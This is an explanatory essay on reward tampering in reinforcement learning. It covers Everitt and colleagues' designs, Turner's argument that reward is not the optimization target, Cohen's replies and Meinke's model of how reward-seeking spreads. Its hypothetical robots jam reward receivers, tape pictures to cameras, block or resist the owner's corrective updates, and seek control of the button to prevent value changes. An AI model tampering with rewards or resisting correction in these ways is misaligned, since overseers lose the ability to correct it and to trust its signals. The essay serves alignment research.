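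*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all *s*, *r* and *u*

Everitt and Hutter prove that, with this change alone, the agent still values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does. Suppose the robot jams its receiver so that it always reads 1, with cups still all over the floor. When the robot sees the 1, it discards every utility function that gives this state any other value, so the state is worth 1 under all the functions that remain.

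Their remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, *B* and *C* give the same probability to each possible reward. If the robot is 80% sure that cans count as trash, *C* gives an 80% chance that binning one is worth 1, *B* gives an 80% chance of receiving a 1, and the action is allowed. For jamming the receiver, *B* gives a 100% chance of a 1. *C* gives only the combined weight of the utility functions that approve of a jammed receiver and a dirty floor, which might be 5%. The numbers differ, so the robot may not do it. With only allowed actions left, the formula reduces to

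*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *C*(*u*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all *s* and *u*

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent can't gain by controlling it. The agent can still learn, because the reward it actually receives changes *C*. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in a fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

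Everitt and Hutter prove the result for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The result requires *B* and *C* to agree whenever nobody has tampered, and they list how to specify such a *C* robustly as an open question. Cohen's ambiguity could also return here. If "the receiver reads 1" is among the candidate utility functions, an accidental press over a dirty floor eliminates the candidates that gave that state a 0, but not this one. If enough accidents left it as the only candidate, *C* would also give a 100% chance of a 1 for the jammed receiver, and the rule would permit jamming.

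### Scoring plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues study a simpler change, which they call *current-reward-function optimization* and credit to Schmidhuber (2007). The agent scores each plan by applying its current reward function to the future it imagines would follow, even if the plan would change that function.

They analyze it with *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, circles for everything else, and arrows for causes. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its reward. So something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Everitt and colleagues stress that such a path shows only that the goal is possible.

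Suppose the person replaces the button with a program on the robot's computer that gives a 1 for each piece of trash the robot bins. One path of arrows now runs from the robot's action to the floor to the reward, and the person wants the robot to use this path. Another runs from the action to the program to the reward, and the robot would use it by rewriting the program.

Let *S*ₜ be the state at step *t*, Θₜ the reward function installed at that step, *k* the present step and *m* the last one. An ordinary reward maximizer adds up

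*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) for every *t* from *k* + 1 to *m*

and the new agent adds up

*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ) for every *t* from *k* + 1 to *m*

The only difference is the subscript on Θ. The robot's next action can alter the program that runs tomorrow, but it can't alter Θₖ, which is already in place. Changing the program therefore no longer directly changes the rewards being added up.

The robot still has an indirect reason to influence its reward program, because whatever program it has tomorrow will guide what it does then. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account when they plan from agents that plan as if they would always follow their current reward function.

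Suppose the robot plans ten steps ahead, and each piece of trash takes two steps, so tidying bins five pieces. Rewriting the program takes two steps, after which it gives a 1 at every step whatever the robot does. The robot then has no reason to move, and stands still. In a separate case, the owner sends an update that rewards watering plants instead, with one plant every two steps. The robot can accept it at no cost or spend two steps blocking it. The scores are:

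| Plan | Ordinary reward maximizer | Present function, later changes considered | Present function, later changes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite the program | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Accept the owner's update | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Block the update, then tidy | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ordinary reward maximizer rewrites the program, since eight steps at 1 each are worth more than five pieces of trash. The other two robots don't. The one that considers later changes foresees itself standing still among the cups, and that future is worth 0 under its present function. The one that ignores later changes wrongly expects to go on tidying after the rewrite, but it would still lose two steps.

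The robot that considers later changes foresees that the owner's update would make it stop tidying, so it blocks the update. The foresight that protects against tampering also makes this robot resist correction. The robot that ignores later changes has no reason to block the update, so it accepts it and then waters the plants.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case in a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks by mistake. The agent can get the function corrected by walking over the user's square, or change it by stepping on other squares. An ideal reward maximizer changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that considers later changes to the function avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores those changes lets the user correct the function and collects diamonds.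 Everitt and colleagues derive these results for ideal planners and leave tests with practical learning algorithms for later work.

The results also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the robot's program, the robot might rewrite it to convince them that it was cooperative. If the agent considers later changes, the results must also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the robot might alter the program to see how its owner reacted.

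Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common method in which an agent learns the value of each action, may naturally ignore later changes, while some versions of a related method, SARSA, may naturally consider them.

### False inputs and mistaken goals

Protecting the reward function does not protect its inputs. If the program counts the trash visible in the camera image, a photograph of a clean floor earns the maximum reward under the current function, so the robot has an incentive to hang one in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues model this in another version of their grid, where the agent can tape small pictures of diamonds to its lens.

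Cohen thinks this is the only tampering problem worth worrying about in agents that plan with a model. He argues that if the designer gives such an agent its reward function, the agent has no need to model the function and won't consider changing it. But he expects the agent to create other agents that gain power and supply it with whichever observations the function scores highest.

Everitt and colleagues answer with a version of Hibbard's idea, in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input instead of its camera images. A robot that has hung up a photograph still believes that the floor is dirty. Cohen objects that this works only in a known environment, which would require people to give the agent a perfect model of the world. The conditions in Everitt and colleagues' paper are weaker, requiring that observations at least sometimes reveal whether the task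 is getting done and that the reward function interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

The second condition is still demanding. One model might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might use (0.1, 0.9) for the same belief. A reward function written for the first model would then reward the robot for believing that the floor is dirty. Even with a fixed model, the robot could look for beliefs that the function scores incorrectly. Demski and Garrabrant list a related open problem, the "ontological crisis", in which an agent discovers that its goal refers to things that don't exist in its improved model of the world. A robot that came to describe the office in terms of materials and surfaces might no longer have anything in its model that corresponds to "trash".

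None of these designs ensures that the goal is right. A robot whose current reward function rewards collecting rocks will collect rocks until somebody corrects it. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended goal, much as in value reinforcement learning. Under their assumptions, such an agent has no reason to distort the feedback, but it does have a reason to get more of it, and they mention that it might forcefully interrogate its user. The agent may also ignore a correction if its designer gave it a wrong model of how feedback relates to what the user wants.

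Another proposal is for the agent to use the reward function its owner would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. That removes the incentive to manipulate the owner, since the agent's actions can't change what the owner would have installed in that imagined case. But the agent might disregard a real correction that the owner wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

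The designs avoid tampering by changing what the planner adds up, so tampering isn't an inevitable result of planning well. Cohen's argument is strongest where the agent has to learn that quantity from signals it can influence. Both sides, however, are discussing agents that compare plans by a score. Everitt and colleagues say their paper concerns only the objective that designers build into the training process, not any objective a trained model may have acquired. In current-reward-function optimization, a programmer chooses between Θₜ and Θₖ in the line of code that scores plans. A network trained by policy gradient has no such line, and its developers can't tell from the reward function whether the network compares anything when it acts, or what it compares.

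## The case that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a network trained by reward probably won't have reward as its goal. He had previously believed otherwise, even after a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

Turner forecasts that deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network, will not produce agents that value their reward signal for its own sake and above everything else. He also thinks a reward function is better read as a schedule for changing the network, because reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Engineers often read it instead as a statement of how good things are, so that a reward of 1 for a binned can means that a binned can is worth 1. Someone could accept Turner's view of reward functions and still reject his forecast, since a desire for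 reward might be one of the grooves.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Suppose the tidying robot can either press its button and leave the floor dirty or clean the floor with the button unplugged. A reward optimizer presses the button. This definition concerns only the agent's behavior, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Højmark and colleagues require such a representation for an agent to count as a reward-seeker. A robot with a strong enough habit of pressing buttons might therefore meet Turner's definition but not theirs.

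### Pizza and trash

Turner's main illustration is a person who eats pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then identifies which thoughts and decisions led to the reward, a step called credit assignment, and makes them more likely in similar situations. The thoughts might be that the shop is nearby, that the friends will be fun, or that a slice close to the mouth should be bitten, none of which is about reward.

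The person might instead have been thinking that pizza would activate their reward circuitry. Credit assignment would then strengthen that thought, and after enough pizza they would act more for the sake of reward. Turner accepts this as a path to wireheading, but argues that the reward-focused thought must occur before it can be strengthened, and that receiving reward doesn't automatically produce it.

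Turner then applies this to a robot much like the one in the office. He calls what the button produces a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". While the robot works, its network is presumably processing information about trash, bins and arm movements, so the button strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns what the button does, and can predict that pressing it will make the robot more likely to press it again. Turner asks why that prospect would attract a robot whose training has only strengthened computations about trash.

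One objection is that the robot might think early on that putting trash away leads to reward, and training would then strengthen this thought. Turner answers that if the robot always tidied in a room with blue walls, it could equally have thought that putting trash away leads to blue walls, and nobody expects it to end up caring about those. This answer works for a robot that does one job in one room, but if the same robot also solves mazes and writes sonnets, the walls change while reward still follows every success. Turner later concedes something close to this, saying that when training covers a broad range of tasks, many of them might strengthen reward-focused thinking, while each strengthens its own specialized skills only in a narrow setting. But he adds that training would favor agents that simply do the rewarded activities just as strongly as agents that focus on reward.

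In the first version of the essay, Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022, because reward can also build new computations. He still thinks it is easier to extend existing ones. For example, a person who already runs away from wolves can learn from one frightening encounter with a bear to run away from large furry animals.

### What the update does

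The mathematics of a simple policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, shows how much of this follows from the training procedure. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the policy picks action *a* in situation *s*. This probability depends on the network's weights, θ. In a task that lasts one step, where action *a* brings reward *r*(*a*), the average reward is

*J* = Σ π(*a* | *s*) · *r*(*a*), summed over all actions *a*

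To raise *J*, the training procedure needs its gradient, ∇*J*, which tells it how much *J* would change if each weight changed slightly. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities contribute:

∇*J* = Σ *r*(*a*) · ∇π(*a* | *s*)

This sum includes the reward for every action, and the robot finds out only the reward for the action it takes. But the gradient of log π is ∇π divided by π, so π · ∇log π can replace ∇π:

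∇*J* = Σ π(*a* | *s*) · *r*(*a*) · ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

The formula now weights each action by how often the robot takes it, which makes the sum an average over the robot's own behavior. One action is a sample from that average. So the robot acts, the reward arrives, and the procedure makes this update:

change in θ = α · *r* · ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

Here α is the step size, a small number. In a task with many steps, *r* is the total reward for the episode, and the procedure sums ∇log π over all the actions in it. The environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the network's weights.

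Reward appears in the update once, as a multiplier, after the robot has acted. The policy's input is *s*. Unless the designers include the reward in *s*, the network never receives it, and after training they could delete the code that computes it without changing anything the robot does. If they deleted the code that computes AIXI's reward, AIXI would have nothing to maximize.

But the formula doesn't describe what happens inside the network between *s* and *a*. The update strengthens whatever made the action more likely, even if that was a prediction about reward. The derivation therefore supports Turner's claim that reward is not by definition a policy's goal, but his forecast also needs evidence about which computations are there to be strengthened.

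### A button worth ten

Suppose that in each episode the robot can bin a piece of trash for a reward of 1, press its own button for a reward of 10, or stand idle for a reward of 0. At first it bins trash with probability 0.6, presses the button with probability one in a million, and otherwise stands idle.

The policy gives each action a score, *z*, called a logit. A rule called softmax turns the three scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total. Under this rule, taking action *i* changes log π of the action taken by 1 − π(*i*) per unit of *z*ᵢ, and taking any other action changes it by −π(*i*). Averaged over the actions the robot might take, the gradient on the logit of action *i* is

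π(*i*) · (*r*(*i*) − *J*)

or the action's probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average.

The average reward at the start is 0.6 × 1 + 0.000001 × 10 = 0.60001. The push on the logit for binning is 0.6 × (1 − 0.60001), or about 0.24. The push on the logit for pressing is 0.000001 × (10 − 0.60001), or about 0.0000094. The push towards pressing is about 25,000 times weaker, even though pressing brings ten times the reward.

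This tiny figure is an average over many runs, most of which contain no press. If the probability stayed at one in a million, 100,000 episodes would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one press. In the other 90% of runs, the reward of 10 would never enter an update. With a step size of 0.1, a single press at the start would raise the probability of another only from one in a million to about four and a half in a million.

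An agent that plans from a correct model of the office compares the reward of 10 for pressing the button with the other rewards of 1 and 0. It therefore presses the button in the first episode, without first having to discover the reward by chance.

Now suppose the robot starts out pressing the button with probability 0.01 in each episode, and still bins trash with probability 0.6. The average reward is 0.7. The push towards binning is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the push towards pressing is 0.01 × 9.3 = 0.093, about half as strong. The robot has a 63% chance of pressing the button at least once in its first 100 episodes.

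Applying the averaged update repeatedly, with a step size of 1, takes the two robots in opposite directions:

| | Pressing starts at one in a million | Pressing starts at one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| First push towards binning | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| First push towards pressing | 0.0000094 | 0.093 |
| Probability of binning after 12 updates | 96% | 32% |
| Probability of pressing after 12 updates | 0.4 in a million | 58% |

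In the first robot, the logit for pressing rises slightly, but the logit for binning rises so much faster that pressing becomes less likely. In the second, the average reward passes 1 after five updates. From then on, binning earns less than the average, so training discourages it even though each piece of trash still earns a reward of 1.

Both robots have the same reward function and the same training procedure, and differ only in how often they pressed the button at the start. In principle, the averaged updates would eventually favor the button in the first robot too, because pressing is the best action available, but that would take vastly longer than any of these runs. Turner considers a robot that bumps the button while exploring. He agrees that this would make it press again, and his advice is to keep the button away from it until it can predict what pressing would do. (He compares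 this to keeping cocaine out of the crib.)

The example gives each action its own logit, but in a real network the same weights affect many actions, so an update that follows one action can change the probability of another that the robot has never tried. A robot that had learned to look for whatever sets off its receiver might reach for the button without ever having pressed it. The calculation shows how slowly a rare action becomes more likely through its own reward, but it doesn't include the effect of updates that follow other actions.

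### Selection and evolution

Many people who expect trained systems to seek reward argue that training keeps the policies that score well, so over time it should produce a policy whose goal is to score well. Turner replies that the same reasoning fails for people. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well they and their relatives passed on their genes, but it produced people who mostly care about other things.

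One counterexample shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce an agent that aims at it. Whether it will do so in machines is a separate question, which Turner addresses with an argument about correlation. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal. If the goal is also the only red object in the room, it selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, if a robot gets reward exactly when trash goes in the bin, one that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants trash in the bin.

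That condition is strict. Whenever the person presses the button by mistake, or misses a cup that the robot has binned, the reward no longer matches the tidying, and a robot that had learned which mistakes the person makes could score higher than one that only tidied.

Cohen discusses the evolution argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He says that people spread their genes pretty well but not amazingly, because evolution is a slow and fairly dumb optimizer. He adds that evolution isn't finished, and he expects that people would move towards pursuing fitness explicitly over many more generations, unless something irreversible happened first. He expects future training algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that earn less reward.

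His second reply is that evolution selects traits only through the number of children real people have. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world could simulate sperm banks in advance, compute which behavior would score best, and train the policy on the simulated cases.

If the first robot practiced inside a model of the office that included the button, it could encounter the button in thousands of imagined episodes, and pressing it would no longer be absent from most training runs. But REINFORCE learns only from episodes that the policy has played out, and it has no model of the world unless someone adds one. Cohen's point about imagined cases is therefore strongest for systems that learn such a model, and weaker for a robot trained only on what it has done. His prediction about faster selection depends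 on algorithms that don't exist yet.

Evolution may also be poor evidence for either side. A critic commenting on the essay pointed out that human brains seem to do a lot besides learning from reward, so the fact that people don't pursue reward is weak evidence about a machine that learns mainly from it.

### Theorems and drugs

Reinforcement learning also has convergence theorems, which guarantee that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm eventually reaches the best policy for its reward function. If these theorems applied to real robots, the argument about habits would describe only an early stage of training.

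Turner uses value iteration to explain why he thinks they don't apply. This method keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation. If one situation brings a huge reward, the method raises the value of the situations that lead to it, then of the ones that lead to those, until the reward has affected the whole table. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding to take. After enough rounds, a person whose choices followed the table would set off to get it.

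Most people don't travel abroad for drugs or become addicts, and Turner argues that this is because the conditions for learning to pursue reward don't hold outside small artificial problems. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so a sensibly designed agent won't explore that way, and it won't try wireheading either. One commenter objected that some people do travel abroad for drugs and some become addicts.

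The theorems describe what happens if the office robot keeps trying every option for as long as necessary. The robot that presses the button once in a hundred episodes comes close enough to this condition for training to make pressing its dominant behavior. The robot that presses once in a million episodes doesn't, and a designer could make a press even less likely by putting the button in a locked room. So Turner's reply holds for a shortcut that training never reaches, but not for one that is a short string of text a model might easily produce.

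### A robot that protects its values

The argument so far is about a robot that doesn't try the button because nothing in its training has led it there. Turner also has an argument about a more capable robot that understands the button and could walk to it.

Turner thinks that before training could produce an agent that cares about reward, it would produce one that cares about something that usually came with reward, such as trash being put away. Suppose the robot now cares about that and can predict the effects of its own training. It foresees that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that wants to press buttons, and that the trash would stay on the floor. That outcome is bad by its present values, so it doesn't press the button. Turner thinks the same reasoning would apply to most goals an agent might have, and that it explains why most people don't wirehead. People who care about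 their dogs, for instance, foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring.

Hibbard gave nearly the same reason for not becoming a meth addict, but he was describing a planner whose designer had written its utility function. Turner's argument requires training to produce an agent that ranks futures by how tidy they are, understands how updates will change it, and acts on that understanding. A robot with only habits wouldn't avoid the button for this reason, because it doesn't weigh futures. The arguments about habits and values therefore apply to different robots, and showing that one robot is safe doesn't show that the other is.

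In the comments, Turner described an agent that has repeatedly been trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry it eats. The agent now faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would retrain it to want blueberries, and so lead to fewer raspberries, it can prevent that retraining by staying out of the maze.

A critic replied that an agent able to predict how an update would change it could also predict the reward of 100, and that any sensible agent with such a model would get the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a learning program that plans with a model of its environment, would do so. Someone else answered that such agents choose by a learned estimate of value, which may not match the reward. Neither side had run the experiment, and the result would depend on whether the agent ranks its options by predicted reward,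 in which case it goes in, or by raspberries, in which case it stays out. The example can't settle which kind of agent training produces, because each side assumes a different answer.

Even if Turner is right about the robot's motives and it won't hold the button down forever, it might still hide the button from the person who left it on the desk. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Everitt and colleagues analyze a robot that behaves the same way when it blocks its owner's update.

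### Whether anyone disagreed

Several readers replied that Turner was correcting a mistake few people made. One of them had helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on trained systems that acquire their own goals, and thought it made the same basic point. Turner cites *Utility ≠ Reward*, which had already distinguished the criterion training uses to optimize an agent from the goal the agent pursues.

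Another commenter thought that the word "agent" caused the trouble, because people use it for both the training algorithm and the policy it produces. The algorithm does look for policies with high reward, so a researcher who says that "the agent" maximizes reward may only mean that. He compared this to biologists saying that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness, which isn't wrong even though human beings don't aim at fitness. He predicted that researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked about the algorithm and the policy separately.

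Turner had cited as evidence a well-known paper, *Reward is Enough*, which proposes that maximizing reward is enough to drive most of the abilities people associate with intelligence. The commenter pointed out that this could be true whether or not the trained policy aims at reward. Turner reread the paper, said he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew his comment, though he still thought people underestimated how common the mistake was.

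In a later retrospective on the essay, Turner describes hearing Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio tell an alignment workshop that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. Turner challenged him, and says that Bengio was incredulous and still disagreed after reading the essay. A reader suggested that Bengio meant the aim of training while Turner meant the aim of the policy. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant trained policies in situations outside their training, because Bengio's next slide cited Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. This is only Turner's account, but it is some evidence that the disagreement was not just about words.

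Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay on LessWrong and credited it with showing that we need an argument to conclude that a policy pursues reward, because this isn't true by definition. He later withdrew the review, then reinstated it with a clarification. He thinks that various kinds of reward-seeking behavior are very likely, and that this is compatible with the essay's main point.

### Cohen on whether models get reward

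The hosts of Hear This Idea put Turner's view to Cohen, along with that of a follow-up essay, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. One host described a breeder who repeatedly picks the best of ten puppies at some task and breeds from it. The later dogs are good at the task, but no dog has ever had a treat, so none has learned to want one. If training a network is like that, the trainer uses reward to choose between policies, and the policy never receives it.

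Cohen suggests dropping the word "reward" and thinking about what the agent has to know. Suppose it plays one unfamiliar video game after another and must work out at the start of each how to win. It can succeed only if it can observe something that shows how well it is doing, most naturally the score on the screen. An agent that does well across many such games must be using the score as information about what to aim for. Cohen counts any observation used this way as reward, and argues that the agent can interfere with it as it can with any other signal that reaches it through physical equipment.

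This is a good answer to the claim that reward never reaches the policy. The REINFORCE formula leaves reward out of the policy's input, but designers can include it, and many useful tasks require some feedback along the way. Cohen's other example is an assistant that learns from remarks like "perfect, that's great". If it treats those remarks as the measure of success, it might consider interfering with what its microphone picks up.

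The answer doesn't cover the tidying robot, whose only task is to put trash in a bin and which has no score to read. Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained system could be like this. He would say that such a system is convinced that reward comes from trash in the bin, while others would say that it just wants trash in the bin, and he considers the two descriptions equivalent. He prefers his own because it draws attention to how biased the system must be to rule out every other explanation of its reward.

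A drawback of the wording is that it makes "reward maximizer" fit nearly any trained policy. A robot that keeps binning trash after the person starts rewarding it for watering plants would count as a reward maximizer with an unshakable false belief, though it would differ in every practical way from a robot that went to find a watering can. Cohen thinks an agent that can't revise its idea of the goal will be less capable. If the star had always been at the right of the screen in training and then appeared on the left, a good agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible, reaching the star or going right, and switch if it got no reward. He notes that agents in some experiments may not get to see the reward, so they can't find out which goal is correct.

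Cohen also returns to his argument that a system can't score very well without trying to score well. The argument has some force for tasks in which the goal changes and the agent must discover it. It is weaker for a fixed task, because a system can be far better than any person at putting trash in bins by trying to do that, rather than by trying to score well.

### What Turner changed

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. Model-free methods adjust what the policy does in each situation without learning to predict what the environment will do next, whereas model-based methods learn those predictions and can plan with them. In the original essay, Turner had already called AIXI an explicit reward maximizer, but said he knew of no real training process that approaches it in the limit. He had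 also acknowledged that some algorithm might produce reward optimizers.

Some critics think the restriction greatly weakens the argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted to LessWrong in 2024, reports that the writer Gwern had argued, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. Another comment dismisses the methods that Turner's claim covers as largely obsolete and says the claim doesn't apply to language models. That goes too far, because developers do train language models with policy-gradient methods. These models differ from the robot because of what they learn before that training begins.

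Turner wrote only one sentence about this in the 2022 essay, saying that starting from a pretrained language model would change the agent's initial computations in a way he hadn't yet tried to analyze. In 2025 he conceded that pretraining weakened one of his arguments. He had reasoned that for reward to become a system's main goal, the system would probably have to start pursuing it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. He had been picturing a robot that someone trains from scratch with a button. A pretrained language model already knows about reward at that stage, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He no longer stands by his blue-room answer for such models, and says that evidence has to settle the question.

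Pretraining can turn the first robot in the worked example into the second by making a rare way of thinking common enough to occur and be rewarded many times during training.

Turner gave two other reasons for considering reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. Pretraining text contains many stories in which clever AIs try to get reward, and a model that represents itself as a clever AI might behave the same way. He had also come to think that language models are easy to steer, so a developer who wanted one to prioritize reward could perhaps just tell it to.

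Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one, and he has published conditions under which he would be wrong. Given a clear choice between getting more reward and completing the task, the model must choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. This behavior must come from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. The model must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests would not count, because Turner classes that as finding an unintended solution to the task.

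The last condition makes the prediction easier to defend than his original claim. His 2022 definition depended only on what an agent chooses when reward and the task conflict. He also accepts that an agent can optimize reward without tampering, by choosing its actions because they score well. A model that studied its grader closely and produced whatever the grader rewarded, without deceiving it or interfering with the scoring process, could meet the 2022 definition without contradicting his prediction.

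## The case that training can produce a policy that seeks reward

The REINFORCE update can strengthen any computation that leads to reward, including a prediction about the grader, so training could produce a policy that seeks reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, accepts Turner's point that training by reward doesn't by itself give a model reward as its goal. But he thinks the possibility that a model will seek reward deserves more attention than most, because a model that aims at something close to reward will earn a lot of it once it understands its situation. A model that aims at something else, such as satisfying its curiosity, loses reward whenever the two conflict, and its trainers can set up such conflicts.

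Many other policies would score well too, so the argument has to explain why training would favor this one.

### From one task to many

A language model learns what a grader is during pretraining, before it receives any reward. Suppose the tidying robot runs on such a model, and its developers train it on hundreds of jobs, from binning cups to watering plants to writing software. Each job strengthens a different set of habits, since the arm movements for binning cups are useless for writing software. But on every job the robot can predict what the person or program checking the work will look at, and if this earns it more reward, every job strengthens the habit of doing so.

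Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, expect a pattern of thought to gain influence over a model to the extent that it leads to behavior that training reinforces. A model facing a new kind of task has no habit suited to it, but may know what would score well. If the model acts on that knowledge, the update strengthens a motive that can also guide it on other tasks. They compare this to pretraining, in which a network learns general patterns of language as well as particular texts, and the general patterns get more of the updates because they apply more widely.

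One experiment supports part of this argument, that variety in training tasks favors general strategies. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) introduces Banyan, a simulated domain that can generate billions of tasks and lets researchers control how they differ. Training on more diverse tasks improved transfer to other sets of tasks. However, the general strategy a policy learns need not be to think about the grader.

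Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a rival outcome they call a kludge, a bundle of narrower motives that together earn as much reward as a single general one. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each might be enough. For example, "pass the tests" covers a thousand different programming tasks if a test suite grades them all. Narrow habits are also quicker to use than reasoning about a grader. A kludge can survive training without being optimal, because many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the hacks that would have earned reward.

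Another objection to this argument is Turner's reply that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives an example in which a model can approach a task with good or bad motives, and both earn the same reward in training but lead to different behavior elsewhere. The approach that starts out more common is reinforced more and becomes even more common, so the model's starting mix of motives decides the outcome. The training scores look the same either way. Variety therefore favors reward-seeking only if thinking about the grader earns more reward on at least some tasks, or improves faster.

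### How reward-seeking could spread

Alex Meinke builds a mathematical model of that situation in *Physics of RL* (2026). He divides a policy's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, *s* the average reward of those attempts, and *l* the average reward of the rest. Meinke calls *l* the local skill, because it comes from habits that may not work elsewhere. The expected reward is

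*J* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *l*

Training changes all three quantities. The model tracks each through its log-odds, which for *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a number that can take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. A small change in the log-odds changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so the push on the log-odds of reward-seeking is

*p*(1 − *p*) · (*s* − *l*)

This is positive as long as reward-seeking attempts do better than other attempts. Both skills also improve with practice. The push on the log-odds of local skill is (1 − *p*) · *l*(1 − *l*), and the push on the log-odds of reward-seeking skill is *p* · *s*(1 − *s*), each multiplied by a constant for how easy the skill is to learn.

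Suppose the robot reasons about its grader in a fraction *p* = 1% of attempts, with an average reward of 0.6 when it does and 0.3 when it doesn't. The push towards reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003. The push on local skill is 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21, because the robot practices that skill in 99% of attempts. If everything is equally easy to learn and the step size is 1, six updates raise local skill from 0.3 to 0.64, while *p* rises only from 1% to 1.01%. Local skill then earns more reward on average than reward-seeking does, so the push on *p* turns negative.

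So on a single task, a head start of 0.3 isn't enough. Reward-seeking needs a bigger advantage, a local skill that is slow to learn, or a reward-seeking skill that improves quickly enough to catch up.

Meinke then adds more training environments, meaning tasks with their own graders, and lets learning transfer between them. If the robot starts to think about the grader more often when binning cups, it may also do so more often when writing software. With 100 environments like the first and full transfer of this tendency, the pushes add up, and each environment gets 100 × 0.003 = 0.3. What happens next depends on which skills transfer too:

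| Environments | What transfers fully | Reward-seeking after six updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1.01% |
| 100 | The tendency to reason about the grader | 6% |
| 200 | The tendency to reason about the grader | 99% |
| 100 | The tendency, and skill at using it | Over 99% |
| 100 | The tendency, and both skills | 0.5% |

If only the tendency to seek reward transfers between environments, reward-seeking peaks at about 6% with 100 environments, then declines because local skill has caught up in every environment. With 200 environments, reward-seeking becomes dominant before local skill catches up. If everything transfers equally, training on 100 environments is equivalent to 100 times as much training on one, and local skill dominates, as it did with a single environment. The argument therefore depends on the claim that task-specific skills transfer poorly.

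Meinke calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the *critical diversity*. It rises as the starting probability *p* falls, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. In the example, while reward-seeking is rare, its total push depends on the number of environments multiplied by *p*, so if it starts out a tenth as common, it needs about ten times as many environments. Pretraining raises *p*, and varied training raises the number of environments. A robot that started without any concept of its reward would have a *p* so close to zero that no practical number of environments would make up for it.

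Meinke also simulated up to 10,000 different environments, with less transfer between less similar ones. More variety still led to more reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as direct skill. The absolute numbers mean little, because he adjusted the simulations to make their critical diversities match at one starting point.

### What the model leaves out

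Meinke warns against taking the model's details too seriously. Real reasoning doesn't divide neatly into two kinds, and the transfer from different environments may not be additive. The model also treats the two skills as separate, so a robot that gets better at programming from habit gets no better at programming to please a grader. Meinke thinks this is probably unrealistic, and a more accurate version would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since a programmer who has worked out what the tests check still has to write the program. He also assumes that the policy is clever enough to infer what the grader rewards and is not penalized for long reasoning.

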